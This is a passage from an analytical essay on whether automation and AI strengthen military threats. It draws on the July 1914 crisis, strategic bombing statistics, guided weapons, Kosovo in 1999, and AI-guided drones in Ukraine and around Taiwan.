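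It is also possible that Germany wanted a war. In the same forum, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because they expected Russia soon to be too strong. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive, but the subtitle of *The illusion of limited war* (Jarausch, 2012) calls his policy in July a "calculated risk". If Copeland is right, Russia could not have deterred Germany with any threat of war, automated or not.

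### The night Bethmann hesitated

Military pressure seems to have produced a concession once. At about 3 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann told Austria-Hungary that it must accept negotiations and that Germany would not let itself be dragged into a world war. Trachtenberg thinks that news of Russia's partial mobilisation changed Bethmann's mind, because until then the Germans had suspected that the Russians were bluffing. Van Evera gives more weight to Britain's warning, which showed on the same day that Britain was unlikely to stay neutral. The two pieces of news arrived so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Bethmann also wanted Russia to take the blame if war came, so his message may not have been entirely sincere.

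If the Russian measure did move him, that is not evidence that rigidity strengthens threats, because the partial mobilisation was the more flexible option. Russia improvised it, announced it openly and directed it away from Germany. It suggested that Russia was serious but left Germany time to respond. The general mobilisation followed the existing plan, and Russia tried to hide it. Within a day Germany had stopped pressing for a settlement and sent its ultimatum.

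### How close was 1914 to an automated threat?

The German plan resembles an automated threat more than anything else in conventional war before computers, except perhaps the minefield. Its trigger was Russian mobilisation, and a prepared response was meant to follow quickly. Unlike a minefield, the plan would start a war between great powers.

But humans still made the decisions. Germany waited for confirmation of the Russian order, sent an ultimatum and let it expire before declaring war. Then, on 1 August, a telegram from London led the Kaiser to believe that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and the Kaiser did not get his way. He did order the troops to stay out of Luxembourg. A small party had already crossed the border, but the main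 advance waited some hours, until he learned that Britain would not keep France out. A leader could still interrupt the plan, even if he could not easily redirect it.

The other difference is secrecy. An opponent can respond only to what it knows and believes, as with any claim of automation. Germany warned Russia on 29 July that it would mobilise if Russia went on mobilising, but it did not explain that this meant invading neutral neighbours almost at once. The army had hidden the planned attack on Liège so well that Bethmann did not know of it and so could not have used it as a threat.

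Germany had a sound military reason for this secrecy. If the Belgians had learned of the plan, they could have strengthened Liège and prepared to blow up its bridges and tunnels. A threat to punish a country, for example by destroying a city, usually still works after the country hears about it, but announcing a plan that depends on surprise makes it less likely to succeed. Many conventional plans depend on surprise to some degree, so they are harder than nuclear retaliation to turn into an open, automatic threat.

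Germany had made Russia back down over the Balkans five years earlier by other means. In March 1909 it demanded that Russia accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Russia had not recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and it gave in within days. By 1914 its army was stronger, and according to Trachtenberg the most influential member of the government wanted to show Germany that Russia would make no more concessions. The earlier retreat had made it harder for Russia to retreat again, much as in Sechser's explanation of why weak states resist strong ones.

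Van Evera suggests that if Germany had openly announced that any Russian mobilisation would bring immediate war in the west, British leaders would have concentrated on stopping Russia from mobilising. They would also have learned that Germany meant to march through Belgium. The invasion of Belgium provoked a strong reaction in Britain in August 1914, and an announcement in July might have brought a clear British commitment to fight while Germany could still draw back.

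## What did aircraft and precision-guided weapons do to threats between states?

The First World War soon became a stalemate between two lines of trenches, and soldiers spent much of the next twenty years looking for ways to avoid another such stalemate. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a historian's essay on air power, traces the theory of strategic bombing to this search. Bombers could fly over the trenches and attack the cities behind them. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general and the best known of the early theorists, expected people in bombed cities to revolt and force their governments to make peace.

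Earlier armies usually had to win before they could hurt an enemy's population. Mehmed's troops couldn't sack Constantinople until they had broken through its walls. Aircraft could make a country suffer terribly on the first day of a war, before its army had lost. People in the 1930s feared bombers much as later generations feared nuclear missiles, so the bomber is a good test of whether a conventional weapon can coerce through terror.

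### The knock-out blow

British planners had little experience of bombing on which to base their forecasts. In the First World War, German airships and bombers dropped about 280 tons of bombs on Britain, killing roughly 1,400 people and wounding 3,400, according to the political scientist Robert Pape in *Bombing to Win* (1996). That is about 17 casualties per ton. By 1939 the British Air Staff assumed 50 casualties per ton and expected Germany to drop 700 tons a day, which would cause 35,000 casualties daily. An official study in 1937 had forecast 600,000 deaths in the first 60 days.

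British leaders still believed that forecast in September 1938, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia that contained its border fortifications. After flying home from a meeting with Hitler, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had looked down on London and imagined a German bomber flying the same course. Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the region, and Germany took it without a fight. A threat depends on what the target believes, so the fear of bombing mattered even though the German air force, the Luftwaffe, could not have carried out the attack London feared.

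Another reason for Chamberlain to concede was that Britain would have been bombed for the sake of a country it could not protect. In March he had written privately that "nothing that France or we could possibly do" would save Czechoslovakia if Germany wanted to overrun it.

A year later Germany threatened Poland, and this time Britain and France did not give way. Pape judges that their civilians were still in great danger and that Poland was just as hard to save. British air defences had improved, however, and officials had more faith in the country's economic strength. Giving in also no longer seemed likely to make them safer, because Hitler had seized the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, less than six months after calling the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe.

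German bombing killed more than 44,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, fewer than the 1937 forecast for just five days. Germany wanted Britain to leave the war, but Britain refused. The Allies later did far more damage to German and Japanese cities, and no popular revolt followed there either. Bombing did help the Allies win. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, note that it weakened strained industries and made the German and Japanese governments spend vast sums on air defence.

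### Rotterdam

The Netherlands surrendered straight after an air raid. Germany invaded on 10 May 1940, and on 14 May it threatened to destroy Rotterdam and Utrecht from the air unless the Dutch stopped fighting. Dutch officers in Rotterdam had begun to discuss terms, and the German commander there tried to call off the raid, but more than 50 bombers missed the signal to turn back. They destroyed the city centre and killed around 900 people. The Dutch commander-in-chief surrendered that evening, with his main forces intact and Utrecht still under threat.

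This looks like the result Douhet predicted, but the Dutch defence had also collapsed. The Dutch had planned to blow up the bridges over the Rhine and hold out behind the water, but German paratroopers seized several key bridges first, and heavy ground forces reached them on 14 May. The Dutch government had asked Britain for help, but Churchill could not send enough.

Warsaw surrendered under bombing in September 1939, while German armies surrounded it. Britain was bombed for much longer, starting in September 1940, but it still had the Channel, a strong navy and an air force that could fight, and it held out. The raid on Rotterdam may have determined the day the Dutch surrendered, but the loss of the bridges had probably already settled the outcome. The raid also shows a danger of threats that nobody can call off in time, because the bombers hit the city while it was already negotiating.

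### Forty cases of bombing

Pape studied every strategic bombing campaign from 1917 to 1991 that he could identify as coercion. He found 33 and split some of them where the target's situation changed, which gave him 40 cases. He left out minor demands, such as a British attempt to make tribesmen in Aden pay a fine, and disputes in which one side had a monopoly of force. He also left out threats so ambiguous that the target might not have noticed them. He counted a case as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

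For each case, he rated the danger to civilians and the target's military prospects. He rated civilian vulnerability high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite precautions, and military vulnerability high if the target's leaders could no longer be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory, even with extra effort. The table shows how many cases succeeded.

| | Military vulnerability low or medium | Military vulnerability high or very high |
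|---|---|---|
| **Civilian vulnerability low or medium** | 0 of 15 | 8 of 9 |
| **Civilian vulnerability high or very high** | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Coercion succeeded in 82 percent of the cases in which the target was in serious military trouble and in 9 percent of the others. Danger to civilians mattered much less. Coercion succeeded in 50 percent of the cases where that danger was high and in 33 percent of those where it was not. Pape concludes that in conventional wars coercion can work through denial, which threatens the target's military prospects, but rarely works through punishment, which threatens its civilians.

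Four of the 40 cases involved nuclear weapons, and he counts all four as successes. In the 36 non-nuclear cases, danger to civilians made no difference to whether coercion worked. It worked in 12 of the 15 cases with high military vulnerability and in none of the other 21.

In most of the conventional cases, the two sides were already at war, so the target expected bombing and automation would have added little to the threat.

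In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape argues that punishment can work in nuclear disputes because the harm is so great that even a small chance of it creates pressure. His data support this only weakly. The two nuclear successes without high military vulnerability are Korea in 1953 and Suez in 1956. Sechser's doubts about the supposed American threat to China apply to the Korean case, and the Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez coincided with heavy American financial pressure on Britain to withdraw.

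Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter extended this research to 1999 in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001). Their sample contained 53 attempts at coercion, of which 19, or 36 percent, succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of success when the others stay the same. Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability and the target's type of government had no effect. Demanding a change of leadership made success less likely.

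Their success rate is almost the same as the 35 percent Downes found for compellence in general. The studies count cases differently, but the similar rates give no sign that aircraft made compellence much easier.

### Can anyone code these cases reliably?

Byman and Waxman object to recording each case as a success or a failure. In 1991, for example, Iraq offered a partial withdrawal from Kuwait but rejected other American demands. Some scholars, including Pape, count the air campaign as a success because Iraq was willing to leave before the ground war. Janice Gross Stein counts it as a failure because the coalition had to send in its army. Yes-or-no coding also puts threats that stiffen resistance in the same category as threats that have no effect. Byman and Waxman would rather ask how much extra force changed the probability of a concession, which is a better question but much harder to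 answer.

War on the Rocks reports that other critics found Pape's categories of bombing too mechanistic. An Air University article with the same title as his book, *Bombing to Win*, accuses him of bias against strategic bombers and credits victory to combined air, land and sea campaigns.

Pape's judgments of what leaders thought of their military prospects may also be circular, because he knew how each case ended. Leaders who give in are likely to have said that the war was going badly. For Ethiopia in 1936, he had no record of the emperor's assessment and relied on an adviser's. Some of his ratings also look loose. He rates British civilians in September 1940 as highly vulnerable, though the bombing killed about 0.1 percent of the population.

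These problems would have to affect many cases to reverse his finding. His theory gets 37 of the 40 outcomes right, while predicting failure every time would get 24 right.

### What guidance changed

An unguided bomb goes wherever gravity and wind take it after release. A guided bomb steers itself, for example towards the spot where an aircraft is pointing a laser. The effect on the number of bombs is enormous. Suppose a bomb destroys a bridge if it lands within 10 metres, and half of all bombs land within c metres of the aiming point. For unguided bombs with a large c, the number needed for a 90 percent chance of destroying the bridge is about

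n ≈ 3.3 × (c ÷ 10)²

If c is 60 metres, the attacker needs about 120 bombs, but if guidance reduces c to 5 metres, a single bomb has a 94 percent chance of success.

Figures for the improvement from guided weapons vary widely. Asia Times says one guided weapon can replace tens or even hundreds of unguided munitions, while Gormley puts the improvement in the 1991 war against Iraq at about tenfold. American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties, or individual flights, against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam before a raid with laser-guided bombs brought it down in May 1972.

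Fewer bombs also mean fewer flights. If an aircraft carries four bombs and defenders shoot down 5 percent of the aircraft on each mission, an attacker dropping 120 bombs needs 30 flights and loses an average of 1.5 aircraft. An attacker dropping one guided bomb needs one flight and loses an average of 0.05 aircraft. Guidance therefore reduced the losses from using force and made force more likely to succeed, but leaders could still choose to stop using it.

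Pape thinks precision matters mainly against armies. Air forces could already wreck cities and factories with enough unguided bombs, but they could rarely hit tanks, trucks or command posts. With guided weapons, aircraft can destroy an army that gathers to fight, and ground troops can defeat one that scatters to hide. He calls the aircraft the hammer and the ground troops the anvil. Guided weapons therefore strengthen a threat of denial, as long as the coercer also has ground troops.

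Guided weapons can also help a defender. The political scientist John Mearsheimer discussed this in a 1979 article on precision-guided munitions and conventional deterrence, which drew a published criticism and a reply from him (Wikipedia, *John Mearsheimer bibliography*). In his theory, a state is likely to attack if it expects a quick victory and unlikely to if it expects a long war of attrition. Guided anti-tank missiles make a quick victory by tanks harder, so they should strengthen deterrence. In 1982 he argued that the Soviet army had no way to counter NATO's growing stock of these missiles (Wikipedia, *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*).

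Military Strategy Magazine criticises his work on NATO for neglecting the alliance's actual plans, doctrine and forces. The missiles are also weak evidence of who gains from precision in general. In 1991 the side with control of the air used guided weapons to help break a large defending army.

### Four threats that led to bombing

The United States led or took a major part in all four of these campaigns. In each, the threat failed before the bombing began.

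| | Demand | Threat before force | What ended the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North Vietnam, December 1972 (Linebacker II)** | Return to talks and accept a settlement | Private warning, after months of earlier bombing | Talks resumed after 11 days of bombing |
| **Iraq, 1991** | Leave Kuwait | UN deadline, backed by a large army | Ground war after almost six weeks of bombing |
| **Kosovo, 1999** | Withdraw Serbian forces and admit a NATO-led one | Threat of air strikes | Yugoslavia accepted terms after 78 days |
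| **Libya, 2011** | Stop attacking civilians and pull back from rebel cities | UN resolution and American ultimatum | Rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi |

Linebacker II relied mainly on B-52s dropping unguided bombs, and North Vietnam shot down 15 of the bombers. Pape treats the bombing of 1972 as a modest success because North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which air strikes could help stop. The bombing from 1965 to 1968 had killed more civilians and achieved less. Sechser doubts that Linebacker II counts as a successful threat, since the United States had to carry out its threat and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 anyway.

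The bombing of Iraq helped ground forces win in about four days. Pape estimates that it killed more than 30,000 soldiers, led another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment behind the front. Even precise weapons depended on good intelligence. American aircraft hit a Baghdad bunker that planners thought was a command post but civilians were using as a shelter, and commanders then cut back strikes on the city.

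Libya announced a ceasefire after the UN resolution, but Qaddafi's forces kept fighting. President Obama had said that Qaddafi must leave power, the kind of demand that Horowitz and Reiter found less likely to succeed. A ruler who expects to lose his position, and perhaps his life, gains little by halting his army. NATO aircraft then attacked Qaddafi's forces from the air while Libyan rebels fought them on the ground.

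Sechser lists the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the operations in Afghanistan and Syria as further American uses of force that resulted partly from failed threats.

### Why did Milosevic yield?

Kosovo is the strongest case that bombing alone can coerce a state, because NATO sent no ground troops into battle and lost nobody in combat. Kosovo was a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority, where Serbian forces were fighting a guerrilla movement, the Kosovo Liberation Army. In October 1998 a threat of NATO air strikes persuaded the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to withdraw some forces and admit unarmed observers. That agreement broke down within months. At talks in Rambouillet, France, in early 1999, Western governments demanded self-government for Kosovo and a NATO-led force to protect it. Milosevic refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

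Hosmer (2001), in *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a study for RAND, argues that Milosevic refused the Rambouillet terms because he thought accepting them would endanger his rule, and because he expected limited bombing and a chance to get a better offer. He underestimated how far NATO would go, much as Pfundstein Chamberlain says other targets of American threats have done. The first raids were limited, as he had expected. Meanwhile, Serbian forces drove almost a million Albanians from their homes and killed thousands, so NATO failed to prevent the violence it had intervened to stop.

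NATO widened its attacks from 29 March and disabled the national power grid on 24 May. Milosevic accepted NATO's conditions on 3 June. Hosmer attributes his decision mainly to the bombing of infrastructure, which made the public and officials increasingly eager for peace. Milosevic also believed that rejecting the terms NATO had offered on 2 June would bring massively destructive raids and threaten his hold on power.

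Hosmer draws partly on testimony from Milosevic and officials who dealt with him directly. This testimony is valuable evidence about a private decision, but a defeated leader has good reason to say that he saved his country from destruction. The US Air Force sponsored the study and had an interest in its conclusions.

Pape thinks Milosevic accepted NATO's terms because he feared an invasion. NATO's bombs had killed about 500 Serbian civilians, a small number by historical standards, and NATO was attacking new strategic targets less and less often. It was also widening supply roads in Albania and, by Pape's count, had more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Pape cites Viktor Chernomyrdin, the former Russian prime minister, who said after meeting Milosevic that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan failed. But Chernomyrdin said this on 8 June, five days after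 Milosevic had accepted the terms, so it is weak evidence about why he accepted them.

NATO had not decided to invade, and Germany and France openly opposed an invasion. Serbian forces still fortified likely attack routes, which suggests their leaders thought an invasion was possible. Byman and Waxman point out that bombing strengthened the threat of invasion, because air superiority would have reduced NATO's casualties in a ground war.

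Destroying Serbian forces in Kosovo probably mattered less. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that air strikes had destroyed or damaged about a third of their weapons and vehicles. But lightly armed troops were enough to expel villagers, and Byman and Waxman think they could have held the province for many more months. The guerrillas drew some Serbian units into the open, where aircraft could hit them, but one of the most effective strikes came on 7 June, too late to have influenced the decision.

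Byman and Waxman give more weight to Russia's refusal to rescue Serbia. Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* has a very different explanation, in which Milosevic accepted the terms as part of a Russian plan to keep north-east Kosovo for Serbia. Russian troops did reach Pristina, the provincial capital, before NATO, but Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania refused to let aircraft carrying reinforcements cross their territory. Milosevic may therefore have thought he was giving up less than he did. But the Russian troops' early arrival in Pristina doesn't prove he had agreed to it in advance.

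NATO also made its terms easier to accept. The June settlement put Kosovo under UN administration and dropped a Rambouillet provision that would have let NATO troops move throughout Yugoslavia. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, overlooked these concessions when he said that NATO got all its Rambouillet terms and more.

Hosmer and Pape disagree about which attack Milosevic feared, but both think he gave in because of what NATO might do next. Their explanations are compatible, and Byman and Waxman conclude that fear of unrest, fear of invasion and diplomatic isolation all contributed to his decision.

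An invented example shows how Milošević's view could have changed. Suppose keeping Kosovo was worth 30 points to him, limited bombing would do 10 points of harm, and all-out attack would do 50. If he put the chance of all-out attack at 20 percent in March, he expected 18 points of harm, less than Kosovo was worth to him, and refused. If he put it at 60 percent in June, he expected 34 points of further harm, more than Kosovo was worth, and gave in.

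Automating NATO's first raids on Yugoslavia would not have made its threat more persuasive, because Milošević already expected them. A machine that was certain to escalate to an all-out attack might have persuaded him to concede in March 1999. But NATO's members could hardly have agreed to build one, since they argued over individual targets.

### Threats that never led to a war

Aircraft and precision-guided weapons made force easier to use and victory more likely, but threats alone still often failed. Lists of bombing campaigns exaggerate how often threats fail, because a threat that works at once leaves no campaign to study. The Sudetenland crisis is one of the few such successes in Pape's data.

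Lists of threats similarly miss some cases, because researchers need a recorded demand, and Pape excludes highly ambiguous threats. Byman and Waxman note that military power exerts pressure all the time, even when nobody makes a demand. A government may abandon a plan because it knows what a stronger state's aircraft could do, and outsiders may never learn of it.

Suppose 100 governments consider seizing a neighbour's territory, and 70 drop the idea because they fear an air campaign. The United States openly threatens the other 30, and 10 back down. The recorded success rate for open threats is 33 percent, although air power restrained 80 of the 100 governments. Now suppose better weapons lead another 15 governments to drop the idea before being threatened, and only 3 of the remaining 15, the most stubborn, back down when threatened. The recorded rate falls to 20 percent, although air power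 now restrains 88 governments.

The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, which fits Mearsheimer's argument about guided missiles. But NATO also had nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders may never have intended to invade, so it is unknown whether the missiles deterred them.

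## Does AI help coercion mainly by improving the chances of winning?

AI could also strengthen threats as guided bombs did, by making its owner more likely to win. The target then gives way because it expects to lose, even though a human leader still decides whether to attack. Most military AI now in use works this way. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI in Ukraine speeds up the search for targets and steers drones over the last stretch of an attack, while humans keep control of decisions to kill. For now, AI is more likely to affect conventional coercion through military strength than through commitment. But in Ukraine it has changed the fighting much more than what threats achieve.

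### From better drones to a successful threat

To do damage with a drone, its crew must find a target in time, get the drone past the enemy's jamming and hit the target. AI can help with all of this. Software such as Ukraine's Delta system searches drone footage for enemy vehicles. Kostiuk and colleagues say this has cut the time needed to choose a target from days to minutes. Jamming often breaks the pilot's radio link in the last few hundred metres, but a small computer with a camera can now steer the drone the rest of the way.

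Breaking Defense (2025) reported a think tank's finding that AI made Ukrainian drones three to four times as likely to hit Russian targets. To see how much that could matter, suppose 100 armoured vehicles attack a defender who has 300 drones, and one hit disables a vehicle.

| | Ordinary drones | Drones with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew finds a target in time** | 50% | 70% |
| **Drone gets past the jamming** | 30% | 90% |
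| **Drone then hits** | 70% | 70% |
| **Chance of success per drone** | 10.5% | 44.1% |
| **Hits from 300 drones** | 32 | 132 |
| **Vehicles still running** | 73 | 26 |

Some drones hit vehicles that are already disabled, so 132 hits leave 26 running. If the attackers need 50 vehicles to break through, they succeed against the ordinary drones but not the others. The defender could also get 132 hits by launching about 1,260 ordinary drones. At $5,000 each, the extra 960 would cost $4.8 million, less than a new Western tank, though the defender would need many more pilots. Large numbers of cheap drones can therefore partly substitute for AI.

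Drones deter an attack only if they change the attacker's decision. If the territory is worth 50 points to the attacker and the war would cost it 20, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 40 percent. Drones that lower that chance from 60 to 30 percent should prevent the attack, provided the attacker knows about them and believes they will work. A state that threatens to seize something unless the target hands it over must instead convince the target that its own defence will collapse.

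### What AI changed in Ukraine

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, titled a report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* because drones still needed operators to identify targets and generally had to stay in contact with those operators. AI guidance has spread quickly since then. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine began fitting it to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026.

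The American-made Hornet is one of the mid-range drones. It costs $5,000, has a range of up to 200 kilometres and carries a 5-kilogram warhead, according to the Kyiv Independent. In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "logistics lockdown", a campaign against the roads that supply Russian troops in the occupied south (Gwara Media, 2026). ISW counted at least 303 mid-range strikes in occupied Ukraine during June and linked Ukraine's wider strike campaign to petrol shortages there and in Russia (*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026*).

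Closer to the front, crews use drones to watch a strip 20 to 30 kilometres deep so thoroughly that they can attack almost anything that moves. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that drones and the lack of air superiority on either side have together made large armoured attacks unworkable. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Fedorov, by then out of office, said in September that drones accounted for more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov was also calling for an "Army of Robots", so he had a reason to stress the importance of drones.

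The newsletter Events in Ukraine is more sceptical about the supply campaign. It cites a pro-Ukrainian analyst's estimate that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads, and a Ukrainian outlet's view that it would take tens or hundreds of times as many strikes to make a big difference at the front. If the estimate means a 3 percent risk on each trip, 97 percent of the cargo still arrives. But a truck that makes 30 trips has about a 40 percent chance of surviving them all, so the campaign could wear down Russia's stock of trucks and drivers long before it causes severe shortages at the front. ISW still expected Russian forces to make small gains in the city of Kostiantynivka that summer, but not a rapid breakthrough.

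### What the threats achieved

Both governments have made demands while these weapons were in use. The last row of the table describes a demand that Ukraine made mostly by sinking ships.

| Demand | Threat | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia to Ukraine:** give up the rest of Donbas | Keep fighting and refuse peace talks | Ukraine refused |
| **Ukraine to Russia:** stop attacking Ukrainian energy sites | Keep striking Russian oil refineries | Russia had not complied by late November 2026, and Putin promised retaliation |
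| **Ukraine and Turkey to Russia:** accept a limited ceasefire in the Black Sea | More Ukrainian strikes on tankers and supply routes | Russia refused in August 2026 |
| **Ukraine to the Russian navy:** stay away from Ukraine's coast | Sink ships that come close | The navy largely kept its distance |

By October 2026 Russia had been publicly demanding the rest of Donbas for more than two years. According to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026), a source close to the Kremlin said that Putin would return to talks only after receiving the roughly 11 percent of the region that Ukraine still held. Meduza (2026) reported that an American plan would have created a demilitarised zone in Donbas, but Kyiv would not surrender the territory. Drones may have helped Ukraine refuse. If they slow a Russian advance and increase its losses, Ukraine has less reason to hand over land that Russia might need years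 to capture. But Russian drones also make it hard for Ukraine to retake land, so Ukraine can't easily compel Russia to leave by threatening to drive it out. Weapons that stop armies on both sides should therefore help deterrence more than compellence.

The refinery strikes hurt Russia more visibly. On 11 October, Reuters (2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky had offered to stop them if Russia stopped attacking Ukrainian energy sites. President Trump announced an energy truce, which Zelensky abandoned within days. In *Ukraine hits Russian refinery as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’*, Reuters described a 15 October strike on a plant that handles nearly 5 percent of Russia's refining. The strikes slowed for a while, then picked up again. By late November they had cut refining by 45 percent, according to industry sources cited in The Straits Times' *Putin says Ukraine hits Russian oil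 plants despite Trump's requests, promises retaliation* (2026).

Russia wanted the strikes to stop, and Washington hoped a pause would bring Moscow back to talks, so the strikes gave Ukraine something to bargain with. But they had not won what Ukraine asked for. Doubt about Ukraine's resolve can't explain that failure, because Ukraine was already carrying out its threat, so a machine that guaranteed the next strike would have added almost nothing. It is also unclear how much of the damage depended on AI, since a refinery doesn't move and a drone can reach it by following programmed coordinates.

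Ukraine had more success at sea. Its drone boats, missiles and aircraft disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and created what Kostiuk and colleagues call a de facto buffer of 100 nautical miles, which protected Ukraine's exports. This is denial, and the fleet changed its behaviour because of the losses it expected. But a missile sank the flagship Moskva, and the drone boats relied heavily on satellite links to human operators, so little of this success was due to AI. Success at sea did not bring a wider settlement either. After Ukraine attacked Russian tankers and supply ships in July 2026, Moscow rejected even a limited maritime ceasefire, according to ISW's assessment of 14 August. Ukraine had already reduced those attacks at the request of US Vice President JD Vance, which may have made it easier for Moscow to refuse.

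### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

The standoff over Taiwan is a purer case of deterrence. The United States and Taiwan try to deter China from invading by threatening to sink the ships that would carry its army across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape", with uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft that would delay an invasion for about a month while other American forces arrived.

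The plan depends on having enough drones. Suppose one drone boat in ten reaches a ship and it takes two hits to sink one. Then 500 boats would sink 25 ships, while 3,000 would sink 150. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had reportedly delivered only hundreds. Taiwan's defence ministry set out plans in 2025 to buy nearly 50,000 drones over the following two years. By Axe's account, Ukraine makes millions of short-range drones and tens of thousands of mid-range ones a year.

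Many of Ukraine's drones would also be of limited use in the strait. Short-range ones could hit ships only near the beaches. A Hornet launched from Taiwan could reach well across the strait, but its 5-kilogram warhead, which can destroy a truck, would rarely sink a large transport. It might still damage radars or landing craft.

War games provide moderate evidence that an invasion can be stopped at sea. CSIS simulated a Chinese landing 24 times for a study published in January 2023. The invasion failed in most of the games, but the United States and its partners lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Anti-ship missiles and submarines did most of the damage, so the result is stronger evidence about sinking ships in general than about drones. In the Atlantic Council's more recent game, underwater drones were helpful but not decisive.

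These games estimate who would win. A threat works only if the other side makes a similar estimate and acts on it, and there is little evidence on whether it would. In CSIS's crisis games, the 29 players responded similarly to the first stage of the crisis whether or not they knew how advanced their rival's AI was. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The games also did not vary the AI's capability, so a large gap might still influence a government.

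The fact that China has not invaded Taiwan does not show that plans to fill the strait with drones deter it, because China had not invaded before those plans existed either. Its leaders may fear American submarines, economic sanctions or nuclear war more than drones. A force built to sink landing ships would also be less suited to stopping a blockade, which China could enforce without landing troops.

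### Showing a weapon without giving it away

A secret weapon can't deter an attack, even if it can win the war that follows. In the earlier example, the attacker holds back if it thinks its chance of winning is below 40 percent. If the defender hides drones that lower the chance from 60 to 30 percent, the attacker still believes it is 60, attacks, and probably loses a war that both sides could have avoided. If the defender reveals the drones, the attacker holds back but starts looking for a countermeasure. Once it finds one that raises its chance to 50 percent, it is no longer deterred.

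In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it, and when they doubt that the opponent can counter it. A state with several ways to find enemy submarines, for example, loses little if the opponent learns to defeat one of them. Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. In 1986 the US Navy publicly described a strategy that included hunting Soviet missile submarines, without explaining how it would find them.

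With AI-guided drones, one of the two conditions favors revealing the capability and the other favors secrecy. A defender can replace software quickly, which makes it safer to reveal, but the opponent may also find a cheap countermeasure, such as a decoy. In a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests that a state show what a weapon can do but hide the technical details. For example, Taiwan could let foreign observers watch drones sink an old ship under heavy jamming but keep the target-recognition software secret.

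Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because crews never practise with it in realistic conditions. Secrecy can therefore weaken the defence as well as the deterrent. But an opponent may discount a demonstration, suspecting that the organisers chose an easy target.

Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* considers crises as well as peacetime. Jensen expects states to reveal secret capabilities as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Opponents who know that weakness can be a motive may take a sudden announcement of a new AI weapon as a sign that the state is struggling militarily.

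### How long does an advantage last?

In Ukraine, countermeasures have arrived quickly. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. In 2024 both armies got around jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. AI guidance then offered a way to avoid jamming without the cable. LB.ua (2026) discusses dummy targets as a possible countermeasure to AI guidance.

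Russia has also adapted without any new technology, by spreading its supplies over more and smaller depots. Ukraine responded by attacking ships in the Sea of Azov more heavily from 6 July 2026, partly to stop Russia from moving supplies by sea instead of by road, according to ISW's 12 July assessment. Russia has meanwhile expanded its own drone campaign against Ukrainian supply routes. In early August, ISW thought Russia might be turning to glide bombs because Ukraine had become better at stopping Russian drones.

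Kostiuk and colleagues divide four years of aerial drone development during the war into eight phases, averaging about six months each. A deterrent for Taiwan has to last for decades. If the armed forces take two years to buy and distribute a drone, it may be out of date before it arrives. They can update software much faster, but new software can't give an old drone a longer range or a better camera.

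A country at peace also has less combat data for training AI. Ukraine retrained public AI models on its own footage from the front, but Taiwan has no comparable footage of Chinese landing ships under attack. If an opponent expects the drones to fail against new countermeasures, the threat may be less effective even if the drones would have worked.

### One technology or several?

In *Disrupting Deterrence*, a RAND study, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues (2022) doubt that any of this would usually determine whether deterrence works. They examined eight kinds of technology, including drones, AI that advises commanders, hypersonic missiles and cyber weapons, and concluded that a single technology is typically "an enabler, not a prime cause, of deterrence failure". States go to war for political reasons, and a temporary technical advantage is unlikely to lead them to risk a major war unless they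 have a strong motive.

Their more worrying cases combine several technologies. An attacker might use cyberattacks to disrupt communications, drones to find targets, AI to choose among them and hypersonic missiles to destroy them. Its leaders might then believe they could paralyse the defender and win quickly. Mazarr and colleagues thought this could matter most in a Chinese attack on Taiwan or in the South China Sea. They expected little effect on a North Korean invasion of South Korea and a minimal to moderate effect on a Russian attack on the Baltic states.

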